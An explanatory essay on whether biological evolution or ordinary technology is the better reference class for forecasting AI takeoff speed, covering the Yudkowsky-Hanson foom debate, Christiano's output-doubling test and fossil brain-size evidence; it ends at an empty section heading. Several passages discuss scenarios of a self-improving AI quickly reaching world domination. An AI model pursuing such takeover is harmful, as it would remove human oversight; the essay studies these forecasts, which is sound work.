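# Biological evolution or ordinary technology as the reference class for AI takeoff

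## AI takeoff and the two histories it is compared with

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. There has been no earlier takeoff to study, so forecasters argue from the histories of biological evolution and ordinary technology.

The first is the evolution of humans from earlier apes. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, which is recent in animal evolution, and only the human line went from stone tools to Moon landings. The second is the history of engineering, in which ships, engines and computers mostly improved step by step and the world economy grew as they did. If AI development resembles human evolution, decades of useful but limited programs could be followed very quickly by machines that far outperform people at almost everything. If it resembles the history of engineering, slightly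 less capable machines will come first and will have changed the world before the stronger ones arrive.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's long summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the timeline of animal evolution, starting 500 million years ago, with that of AI research, starting in the mid-1950s. On this scale, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research, so an AI at a chimpanzee's level would precede one at a human level by about a year. Alexander calls the comparison forced. Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden still matters for preparation, because in a gradual takeoff researchers and governments can test weaker systems and correct their mistakes, while in a sudden one the safety methods that exist at the start have to work the first time.

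Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a sudden takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has been the leading gradualist since then, but according to Alexander, even he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### Speed and continuity

"Fast takeoff" can mean a takeoff that is over quickly or one that breaks from the trend before it, and people often confuse the two.

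In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long they take. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Continuity is a matter of trend. Progress is continuous when it stays near its earlier trend, and discontinuous when it jumps many years ahead of that trend at once. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on AI, expresses the size of a jump in years. The worked example in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) runs as follows. Some measure of performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100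 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the invention came 95 years early:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

The result depends on which quantity someone plots and how they draw the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves how to draw the trend to judgement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.

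A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* argues that it could last less than a year without any discontinuity, because progress is already so rapid by then. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* adds that if the AI systems of each stage help build the next, a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, which lacks that help. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, since a single breakthrough might put AI decades ahead of trend but still leave it far from its final level, with slow work to follow.

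A smooth curve can also have abrupt consequences. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. In a pile of uranium, each neutron sets off reactions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. Adding uranium raises that average smoothly, so a small addition can push it past one. They think something similar happened to human ancestors, whose brains grew in small steps. Anyone who claims that AI will be "continuous" therefore needs to say whether they mean in computing power, in test scores, or in effects on the world.

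### Christiano's test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) measures takeoff by its effects on world output, the total value of goods and services that people produce. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling arrives without an earlier four-year doubling. The four years must end by the time the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, any four-year interval containing that doubling would count, as long as output did not shrink in the other three years.

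World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. On the "slow" path, the world economy therefore grows as much in four years as it now does in 25, and then speeds up again. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even in the view specialists call slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI being able to do scientists' intellectual work. Many people outside the debate expect neither a slow nor a fast takeoff. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls their position "no takeoff", meaning that growth never reaches such rates.

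Historical cases can help calibrate the test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled within four times that number. It found two, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, with no earlier doubling inside 4,000 years. The period between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably also qualifies, though the estimates for that era are sparse.

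Yudkowsky objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently capable AI abruptly ended the human world. Part of his reasoning is that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, so weaker AI may have little effect on output however smoothly its abilities improve. This is a fair objection to using Christiano's test to measure AI's abilities. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects grow, which is what Christiano's test measures.

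### Reference classes and the two views

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to get a base rate for a new case. Forecasting from these past cases is called taking the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view instead uses a causal account of the new case, covering its parts, its plan and the obstacles ahead.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the difference from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members wrote down estimates of how long the work would take, which ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

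Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the lesson into a method in which forecasters find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and estimate where the new project falls in it. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one.

More than one reference class can meet those two demands. Suppose a city plans a road tunnel with a budget of 100 million euros. Flyvbjerg gives an average cost overrun of 20.4% for roads and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, so the project should cost about 120 million if it is classed as a road and about 134 million if it is classed as a tunnel. Both classes are reasonable, and the averages don't show which one to use. The difference between classes can be much larger. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021),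 which uses data from 2,062 public projects, puts the average overrun at 24% for roads and 85% for dams.

An engineer would probably choose the tunnel class because digging runs into surprises. The head of a large infrastructure company gave Flyvbjerg and Bester that explanation, among others, for an overrun on a rail line with long tunnels. But this is a causal argument about how tunnels go wrong, so the engineer would be using an inside view to choose the reference class for the outside view.

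Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes that have no precedent. Both limits apply fairly strongly to AI.

### The evolution class and the technology class

AI takeoff can be compared with the rise of humans (the evolution class) or with engineered technologies and economic growth (the technology class). Yudkowsky and Soares make the current case for the evolution class. They argue that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and that the main visible difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, yet only humans built rockets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the technology class and reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so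 a technology in this class can still be a major one.

| | Evolution class | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The brains, bodies and way of life of one line of apes | The performance of a device, or the output of an economy |
| What researchers measure | Brain volume, tools, the number and spread of people | Speed, size, power or cost; world output and its doubling time |
| What does the searching | Natural selection, and later people who learn from one another | Inventors and firms that aim at useful results |
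| How many cases | One | 38 trends in AI Impacts' collection; two great economic speed-ups, farming and industry |
| What it assumes about AI | A modest change in size or design can open up many abilities at once | Developers work directly on usefulness, so slightly weaker versions come first and already matter |

The row on cases shows the source of much of the trouble. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The technology class does give frequencies, but AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its count of jumps is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

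The technology class also includes both single inventions, each with its own measure of performance, and whole economies, where thousands of inventions add up. The two can follow different patterns. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive some 7,000 years ahead of trend, with no clear gain in explosive power per unit of cost. Economies can change pace without any such leap in a single device, as Hanson thinks they did when gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Barnett also points out that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

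Both sides of the debate over sudden or gradual takeoff use examples from technology. Besides comparing humans with chimpanzees, Yudkowsky cites the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin as examples of sudden change, and Christiano answers with ships, computers and chess programs as examples of gradual change. Alexander calls exchanges of this kind "reference class tennis", a term that people who follow this debate had already been using for a long time.

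### How natural selection and network training work

Natural selection acts on populations. Individuals differ, partly because random copying errors, or mutations, alter their genes. Some variants leave more offspring under current conditions, so their genes become more common. Over many generations, small differences accumulate into an eye or a larger brain. A change that helps only in combination with ten later changes gives no advantage until they appear, so selection cannot favor it in advance. Because a large brain needs a lot of food, intelligence spreads only where it still leads to more surviving offspring. Genes also carry very little of what an animal learns. A chimpanzee that finds a better way to crack nuts passes on the skill only if others copy it.

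A neural network is a program that consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which fix how strongly each of many simple units influences others. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion of them, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text without its next word, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and expresses the error as a single number, E. It then calculates, for every parameter w, how E would change if w rose slightly, and moves each parameter a small step the other way:

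new w = old w − (step size) × (change in E per unit change in w)

Training a large model by gradient descent means repeating this step a great many times over an enormous body of text. More parameters and more text both require more arithmetic, so the computing power a developer can afford limits how far training can go.

Researchers run a slower search around this process. They decide how to arrange the units, what data to use and what counts as an error, then try variants and keep the ones that work. Human history also has a slow outer process that shapes a learner and a faster inner process in which it learns. Natural selection shaped the brain over hundreds of thousands of generations, and each brain then learned within one lifetime. Gradient descent doesn't match either biological level exactly, because it builds the network's abilities from scratch, as selection did for brains, but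 learns directly from data, as a living brain does. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent absorbs patterns far faster than evolution produces genes, though he thought the patterns were shallower.

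## The opening arguments between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over takeoff in alternating posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky defended what he called "foom", a jump in ability that makes one AI far smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or hours. Their posts and comments make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

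In "Setting the Stage", Hanson writes that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would matter more than almost anything before it and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They also agreed that it could come from hand-written programs or from emulations, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. They disagreed about whether a single hand-written program would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

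### Yudkowsky on changes in the search

Yudkowsky's argument starts from optimization, by which he means hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. If someone assembles the parts of a car at random, the result will almost certainly not move, so any process that reliably produces cars must be doing a lot of optimization. Natural selection optimizes by keeping the variants that reproduce, and people optimize by thinking.

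"The First World Takeover" applies this idea to the origin of life. Before life, a star that burned unusually long did not pass that trait on to the next star, so every new star had the same odds of burning long. The first replicator, a molecule or group of chemicals that copied itself, did pass on its traits. Yudkowsky supposes that the odds of such a pattern forming by accident were one in 10³⁰. With ten billion copies, an observer's odds of coming across it would be one in 10²⁰, which is still tiny. Copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies, because they produced variants for natural selection, which could then build on the best ones so far.

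Yudkowsky imagines someone replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would have shrunk, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, because modern cells carry the results of evolution's long search. He concludes that the quantity of material, whether living matter or goods, is a poor guide to how far a search has progressed. He also thinks that nobody could have predicted the first replicator from any earlier trend.

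In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky breaks the speed of a search into three parts: how good the nearby alternatives are, how many resources the search has, and how much searching it gets out of those resources. Most of the famous steps in evolution opened up better alternatives. Sex changed the search itself, because it let selection combine genes from two parents. Such changes are rare because selection cannot favour them for speeding up evolution later. Yudkowsky sees almost none between the first sexual many-celled animals and humans. Brains became more capable over that time, but what a cat learned was lost when it died. Humans pass ideas on through language and writing, so their ideas accumulate far faster than genes change.

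### Two observers who have never seen an intelligence

"Surprised by Brains" is a parable about this second break. Two observers have watched the universe up to the arrival of early humans but have never noticed an intelligence, including their own. The Believer predicts that brains with language will design complicated machines within millennia or even centuries, about a thousand times faster than evolution could.

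The Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and have done nothing of the kind. He adds that a stone hand axe is crude compared with a dividing cell, and asks what brains would build with, since they lack ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. The Believer can only answer that they will think of a way. The Skeptic then argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and humans should profit from trading with them. The Believer says that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than whatever the chimpanzee gives back is worth, and that small improvements to a brain may bring very large returns. When pressed for a reason, the Believer can offer only half a dozen guesses.

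The Skeptic's objections all sound reasonable, but the Skeptic turned out to be wrong. Even the Believer underestimates the speed of progress, expecting about a million years between the invention of something like writing and the building of machines as complicated as cells.

Yudkowsky often criticised other people's forecasts as "surface analogies", which match cases by outward likeness and ignore their causes. A reader asked in the comments how this parable was any different. He replied that it was a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended. He had picked it using knowledge that the parable doesn't contain, and he meant it to counter the feeling that a sudden takeoff is absurd. The parable refutes the objection that nothing like a sudden takeoff has ever happened, but it gives no reason to think that one will happen with AI.

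For that, Yudkowsky needs the rest of his argument, which he had outlined that June in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The speed at which useful designs accumulate depends mainly on the process that searches for them.
2. The great breaks in history came when a new kind of search began, first natural selection and then human thought.
3. Since then the searcher has hardly changed. People invented writing and science, but they still think with the brains that the first farmers had.
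4. An AI that understood its own program could improve the part that does the searching, and the improved version could do so again.
5. Its progress could therefore break from trend at least as sharply as human thought broke from evolution, and past growth rates set no limit on it.

He illustrates the fourth step with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. In symbols, with x for distance, t for time and c for a constant:

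dx/dt = c becomes dx/dt = c·x

Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI would make little progress at improving itself, because it could not find improvements worth making. Above some threshold of ability, he expects each improvement to help the AI find further ones, so its abilities would grow rapidly.

Hanson disputed the second premise. He argued in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" that if changes to the search mattered most, growth should have sped up most when those changes happened. He counted perhaps two that fitted among five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals. He also argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar factors, although Yudkowsky's theory seemed to make the arrival of humans far more important than the other two.

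Yudkowsky answered that population counts and fossils measure the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy can replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. He is right about the wolves, but his answer makes his theory much harder to check. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky responded that he only wanted to use the theory to answer coarse questions, such as whether a smooth takeoff would need a lucky coincidence of rates.

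### Hanson on tools that improve tools

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that this would work. Such loops are common, and most soon run out of improvements. He counts at most three in human history that changed the world economy's growth rate substantially and for a long time.

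Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building more tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. "Engelbart as UberTool?" asks what odds anyone should have given his team of taking over the world, since it had the right idea decades early and the skill to pursue it. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern computers would have helped him much, because tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and a large community of builders and users is usually needed to find them.

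Hanson argues that self-improving loops are ordinary and that world-changing ones are very rare. When growth did speed up, with farming and with industry, the gains spread widely. Anyone who expects a single AI project to be the exception has to explain what sets it apart. He grew impatient waiting for Yudkowsky to do this, so he wrote out the case himself in "AI Go Foom": a machine can rewrite its whole program, it improves faster as it gets smarter, and a system that grows faster eventually overtakes every other, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage in growth, one computer could go from below human level to world domination in days. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of that advantage, which is an assumption. Hanson had also pointed out that a machine might be able to change any part of itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

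Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart gives the best account of what the advantage would depend on. He compares a self-improving loop to the uranium pile described earlier, in which everything turns on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. His example of a loop that dies out is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster. It can now look for 20% more improvements in the same time, which brings the total gain to 24%. The next round brings it to 24.8%, and so on:

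20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 25%

Each round adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so the total gain never passes 25%. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools worked like this, because a mouse makes it easier to edit text but the brain still does the hard work of having ideas. Engelbart's team also took nearly all its technology from outside. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. An AI would differ if it could do more and more of that outside work itself.

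Whether a program can keep improving itself is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky's one example was discouraging. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It beat human players to become champion at a war game. Then its improvements stopped leading to more improvements, and Lenat could not get it any further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that solves a whole range of problems at once. His explanation may be right, but it implies that a program needs more than the ability to rewrite itself to keep improving, as Hanson had said.

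They also disagreed about what makes a good comparison. Hanson objected to hearing his comparisons called surface analogies. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he uses the example of a hammer. Someone carrying it in a tool kit should compare it with things of the same weight and size, while someone hanging it on a wall should compare colour and texture, and neither comparison is deeper. For AI he chose the concepts that economists use to study innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. In those terms, the arrival of humans, farming and industry are alike. Yudkowsky replied that grouping self-improving AI with farming nearly settles the argument. Hanson's reason for the grouping was that all of these events suddenly sped up growth, but this similarity in effects did not address Yudkowsky's question about their causes.

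### Whether innovations leak

The two came closest to a direct clash in the comments under "Surprised by Brains". Hanson accepted that humans had left chimpanzees far behind, but attributed this to the barrier between species. When the ancestors of humans evolved better brains, chimpanzees could not acquire the genes for them, so the improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far the first person to have one can pull ahead. Hanson thought this was why the first farmers and the first industrial nations had gained much smaller leads. He asked what barrier would stop AI innovations from leaking too.

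Yudkowsky found the answer obvious. He argued that an AI would improve mainly by rewriting its own mind. Even if AIs traded these improvements, a person could not install a better algorithm in the cortex or swap in faster neurons. Humans can now move genes into other species, but they first needed an enormous technological lead.

Hanson was not satisfied. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, the others would not pick up the improvement, and why an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade. In a later post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, he added that running on silicon and being able to rewrite one's own code give no single project an edge, because every competing AI team has both.

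Hanson was talking about the distance between the leading AI project and the next one, and Yudkowsky mostly about the distance between AIs and people. Both can be right, because innovations could pass freely among AIs while humans, who can't use them, fall behind as chimpanzees did. A takeoff like that would have no single winner but could still be extremely fast. Hanson expected the next change in growth to leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. His point about leaks is therefore evidence against one machine taking over the world, but it is little evidence about how fast AI as a whole might pass human ability.

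Even between AI projects, leaks can prevent a large lead only if they spread faster than the leader grows. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Hanson replied that human projects still leak far more than early humans did to chimpanzees, and he couldn't see how the first team to emulate a brain would be much more than a year ahead. The advantage from secrecy depends on how fast the leader is growing. In six months, a firm growing at the rate of today's world economy gains about 1.4%, while one whose output doubles every month grows 64-fold.

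### How their predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the debate for predictions that the following 15 years could test. For each one, it compares how surprised a reader who had believed Yudkowsky and one who had believed Hanson would have been by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
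| Is Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI programs or brain emulations? | AI programs | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as their designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help the others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
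| What will drive progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need what humans have already learned? | Not much, given the right design | Very much | Unclear |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Many small ones | Depends on the reading |

According to the post, Hanson comes out slightly ahead overall, though other weightings could give anything from a draw to a clear win for him. Yudkowsky has said that he himself came off better.

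Yudkowsky's worst mistake was probably about computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Most people date modern AI from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that its designers trained on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger than they otherwise could have. For most of the next decade, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress on their own machines if someone had sent them the later papers. Yudkowsky made a similar defence in 2021, when he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the field relied on huge computers because of its researchers' cognitive limits. This may be true, but it's hard to think of anything an AI laboratory could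 do that would be evidence against it.

The verdict on sharing is less well supported. The post points out that AI designers have largely settled on one kind of network, the transformer, and that they can reuse parts of a trained network or even average the parameters of two. Commenters answered that averaging works only for networks that shared a starting point and their early training, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. One also thought the post had misread Yudkowsky on whether improvements spread. His original argument was indeed about changes an AI makes to its own code, whereas the post counts improvements that human researchers publish.

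Each man can point to a system that supports his view of how much human knowledge matters. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind released in 2017, reached a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said that this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge. Large language models fit Hanson's view better because they learn from an enormous body of human writing, but they contradict his view of how machines would acquire human knowledge. He had expected programs that could use Cyc to arrive well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, and he had called it pure fantasy that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

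GPT-3 also surprised Yudkowsky. He told Ngo that it had a simpler design than he had argued for in 2008 and generalised more widely. He counted this in his favour because Hanson had expected systems to need separate training for each specialised field, so the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own had been. The result does fit Yudkowsky's side of that dispute, but it fits a sudden takeoff less well, because GPT-3 had broad ability while still far below human level in most respects.

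Hanson's more recent views on the danger are hard to compare with Yudkowsky's. The 2023 post gives Hanson's probability of "doom" from AI as below 1% and Yudkowsky's as above 99%. But one commenter recalled Hanson giving a probability of about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another pointed out that Hanson's idea of a good future includes outcomes that Yudkowsky would call doom.

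If readers still disagree about who won after the results are in, the predictions were probably too vague to score. One reviewer of the post compared this kind of writing to astrology, which also looks like successful prediction in hindsight. The items in the table show how each man pictured AI research, and Hanson's reliance on established economic ideas served him fairly well there. The items do not test what happens once an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, which is where forecasts based on the two histories differ.

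"Setting the Stage" gives the only numbers for how likely a single AI is to suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. If the probabilities are exactly 1% for Hanson and 10% for Yudkowsky, such an event would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one. If AI reached and passed human level without such an event, the outcome would favour Hanson by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one.

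## Fossil and brain-size evidence on how fast humans pulled ahead

How useful evolution is as a reference class for AI takeoff depends on what changed in human evolution and when. Human skulls grew gradually over millions of years, while the human population grew very little until the last 12,000 years and then grew extremely fast. A forecaster's view of how quickly humans pulled ahead therefore depends on which of the two they measure.

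### Skull volumes

Brains seldom fossilise, but the space inside a skull closely matches the size of the brain it held. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average volumes for hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Modern chimpanzees average 405 ml. The table sets the hominin averages beside the main archaeological finds of each period, with the usual textbook dates for fire, farming and writing.

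| Years ago | Hominin | Average volume | What archaeologists find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | *Sahelanthropus* | about 365 ml | No tools |
| 3.9–3 million | *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | No undisputed tools |
| 2.5 million | *Australopithecus garhi* | 450 ml | Simple stone tools, from at least 2.6 million |
| 1.9–1.5 million | *Homo ergaster* | 825 ml | Handaxes, from about 1.7 million |
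| 1.3 million–110,000 | *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 959 ml | Few new kinds of tool for a long time; traces of fire from about 1 million |
| 600,000–200,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | Throwing spears, tools with handles, shelters; regular use of fire |
| 230,000–12,000 | *Homo sapiens* before farming | 1,499 ml | Symbolic behaviour, from about 100,000 |
| 12,000–today | *Homo sapiens* today | 1,330 ml | Farming, from about 12,000; writing, from about 5,000 |

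The figures for *Sahelanthropus* and *Australopithecus garhi* come from one skull each. Brain volume rose by about a fifth in the first three or four million years. Between 2.5 million years ago and the late Ice Age it rose 3.3-fold, doubling about every 1.4 million years.

Researchers disagree about whether this growth came in steps. Tattersall and colleagues think it did, mostly when new species appeared. East African skulls from between two million and 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth, and much larger brains then appear with *Homo heidelbergensis*. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached the opposite conclusion from 285 skulls. They separated growth within each species from differences between species, allowing for body weight and for uncertain dates and family trees. Later members of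 a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. This growth within species explained the overall increase and was faster in more recent species.

Much of the disagreement over whether brain size grew gradually or in steps comes from how researchers classify fossils. They put large-brained fossils into large-brained species, which can make a smooth increase look like a series of steps. Schoenemann (2013), in *Hominid Brain Evolution*, plots the skulls individually, without species labels, and sees no obvious steps. Püschel and colleagues also tried other ways of classifying the skulls and got much the same answer, so the gradual reading has the better support. Even on the stepwise reading, the largest steps added a few hundred millilitres, and nobody has found a leap from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one.

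Brain growth did speed up, however. The curve that Schoenemann fits to the skulls of apes, monkeys and hominins passes through about 205 ml at ten million years ago, 863 ml at one million and 1,414 ml at 100,000. It rises about 660 ml in the first nine million years and another 550 ml in the next 900,000. His graph has a logarithmic time axis, which gives each tenfold stretch of time the same width, so the acceleration looks like a nearly straight line.

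Allowing for body size makes the change look sharper. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) compares each hominin's brain size with the size that the general primate pattern predicts for its weight. The australopithecines, the small-brained hominins that preceded *Homo*, follow the same trend as some other primates, while relative brain size in *Homo* rises steeply from about 2.5 million years ago. But a straight line also fits the data points closely without the two earliest. Relative brain size can also rise while brains shrink, as it has since the late Ice Age, because people's bodies have shrunk more than their brains.

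### Neuron counts and the elephant

Volume is a rough guide to how many neurons a brain contains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count brain cells by turning tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. She explains in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) that a tenfold increase in neurons goes with a 35-fold larger brain in rodents but only an 11-fold larger one in primates. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kg, the weight of a human brain, would have about 12 billion neurons. A primate brain of that weight should have about 93 billion. Humans have 86 billion, so the human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected of a primate brain its size.

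Chimpanzees are usually said to have about 28 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number, though this is an estimate based on the same primate rule. The gap fits a simple version of the evolution reference class, in which more of the same parts led to very different abilities. Herculano-Houzel points out that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, yet only the step to humans led to cities. She suggests that ability may grow much faster than the number of neurons, perhaps with a threshold. Neuron counts can't test this because they don't measure ability.

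Cell counts also leave out how the cells connect, and a brain with the expected number of cells can still have an unusual layout. According to Schoenemann, the main area of cortex that controls movement is only about a third as large in humans as the primate pattern predicts, so other parts of the human cortex must be larger than predicted.

Elephants are an awkward case for any theory that explains intelligence by the number of neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in humans. The researchers concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex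 is what matters for intelligence. This may be right, but they had earlier proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, and elephants score far higher than humans on that measure. The hypothesis fits elephants only because the researchers narrowed it to the cortex after seeing these results.

Counting only cortical neurons also shrinks the gap that the evolution class relies on. Humans have roughly twice as many as other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, and people differ from one another by about as much. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages between 10 and 21 billion neurons. In each, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest. Herculano-Houzel warns that patterns across species need not hold among individuals, but a twofold difference in cortical neurons is probably not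 enough by itself to explain why people talk and chimpanzees don't.

*Homo floresiensis* is another reason for caution. This hominin was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 ml, within the chimpanzee range, but it could make sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

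### Brains, tools and population

The first toolmakers had brains barely larger than a chimpanzee's, and the brains of the australopithecines did not grow noticeably once they had tools. Handaxes came about a million years later. Their makers refined them but invented little else until *Homo heidelbergensis*, whose larger brains appear along with spears, handles and shelters, the closest match between larger brains and new tools in the record.

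Brain size and technology then stopped advancing together. *Homo sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, and a skull from 160,000 years ago already had a brain volume of about 1,450 ml. Farming began in the last 5% or so of the species' history and writing in the last 2%. By then brains were shrinking, with the average falling from 1,499 ml in the late Ice Age to 1,330 ml today, a loss of about 11%.

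Population grew the most suddenly of the three measures. Perhaps five million people were alive when farming began, and more than eight billion are alive now. The average doubling time was about 1,100 years, compared with 1.4 million years for brain volume during its fastest long rise. The sudden changes in human history were therefore in what people did and how many of them there were, and they came after the brain had stopped growing.

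Yudkowsky and Soares argue that brains grew in small steps until the animals that had them could do something new. Their argument is consistent with this evidence, but if larger brains made farming and cities possible, a forecaster has to explain what changed during the some 200,000 years before either appeared. Language and accumulated knowledge are obvious candidates. Anyone who applies this history to AI also has to say whether a new system would face the same delay.

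### Did larger brains bring smaller returns?

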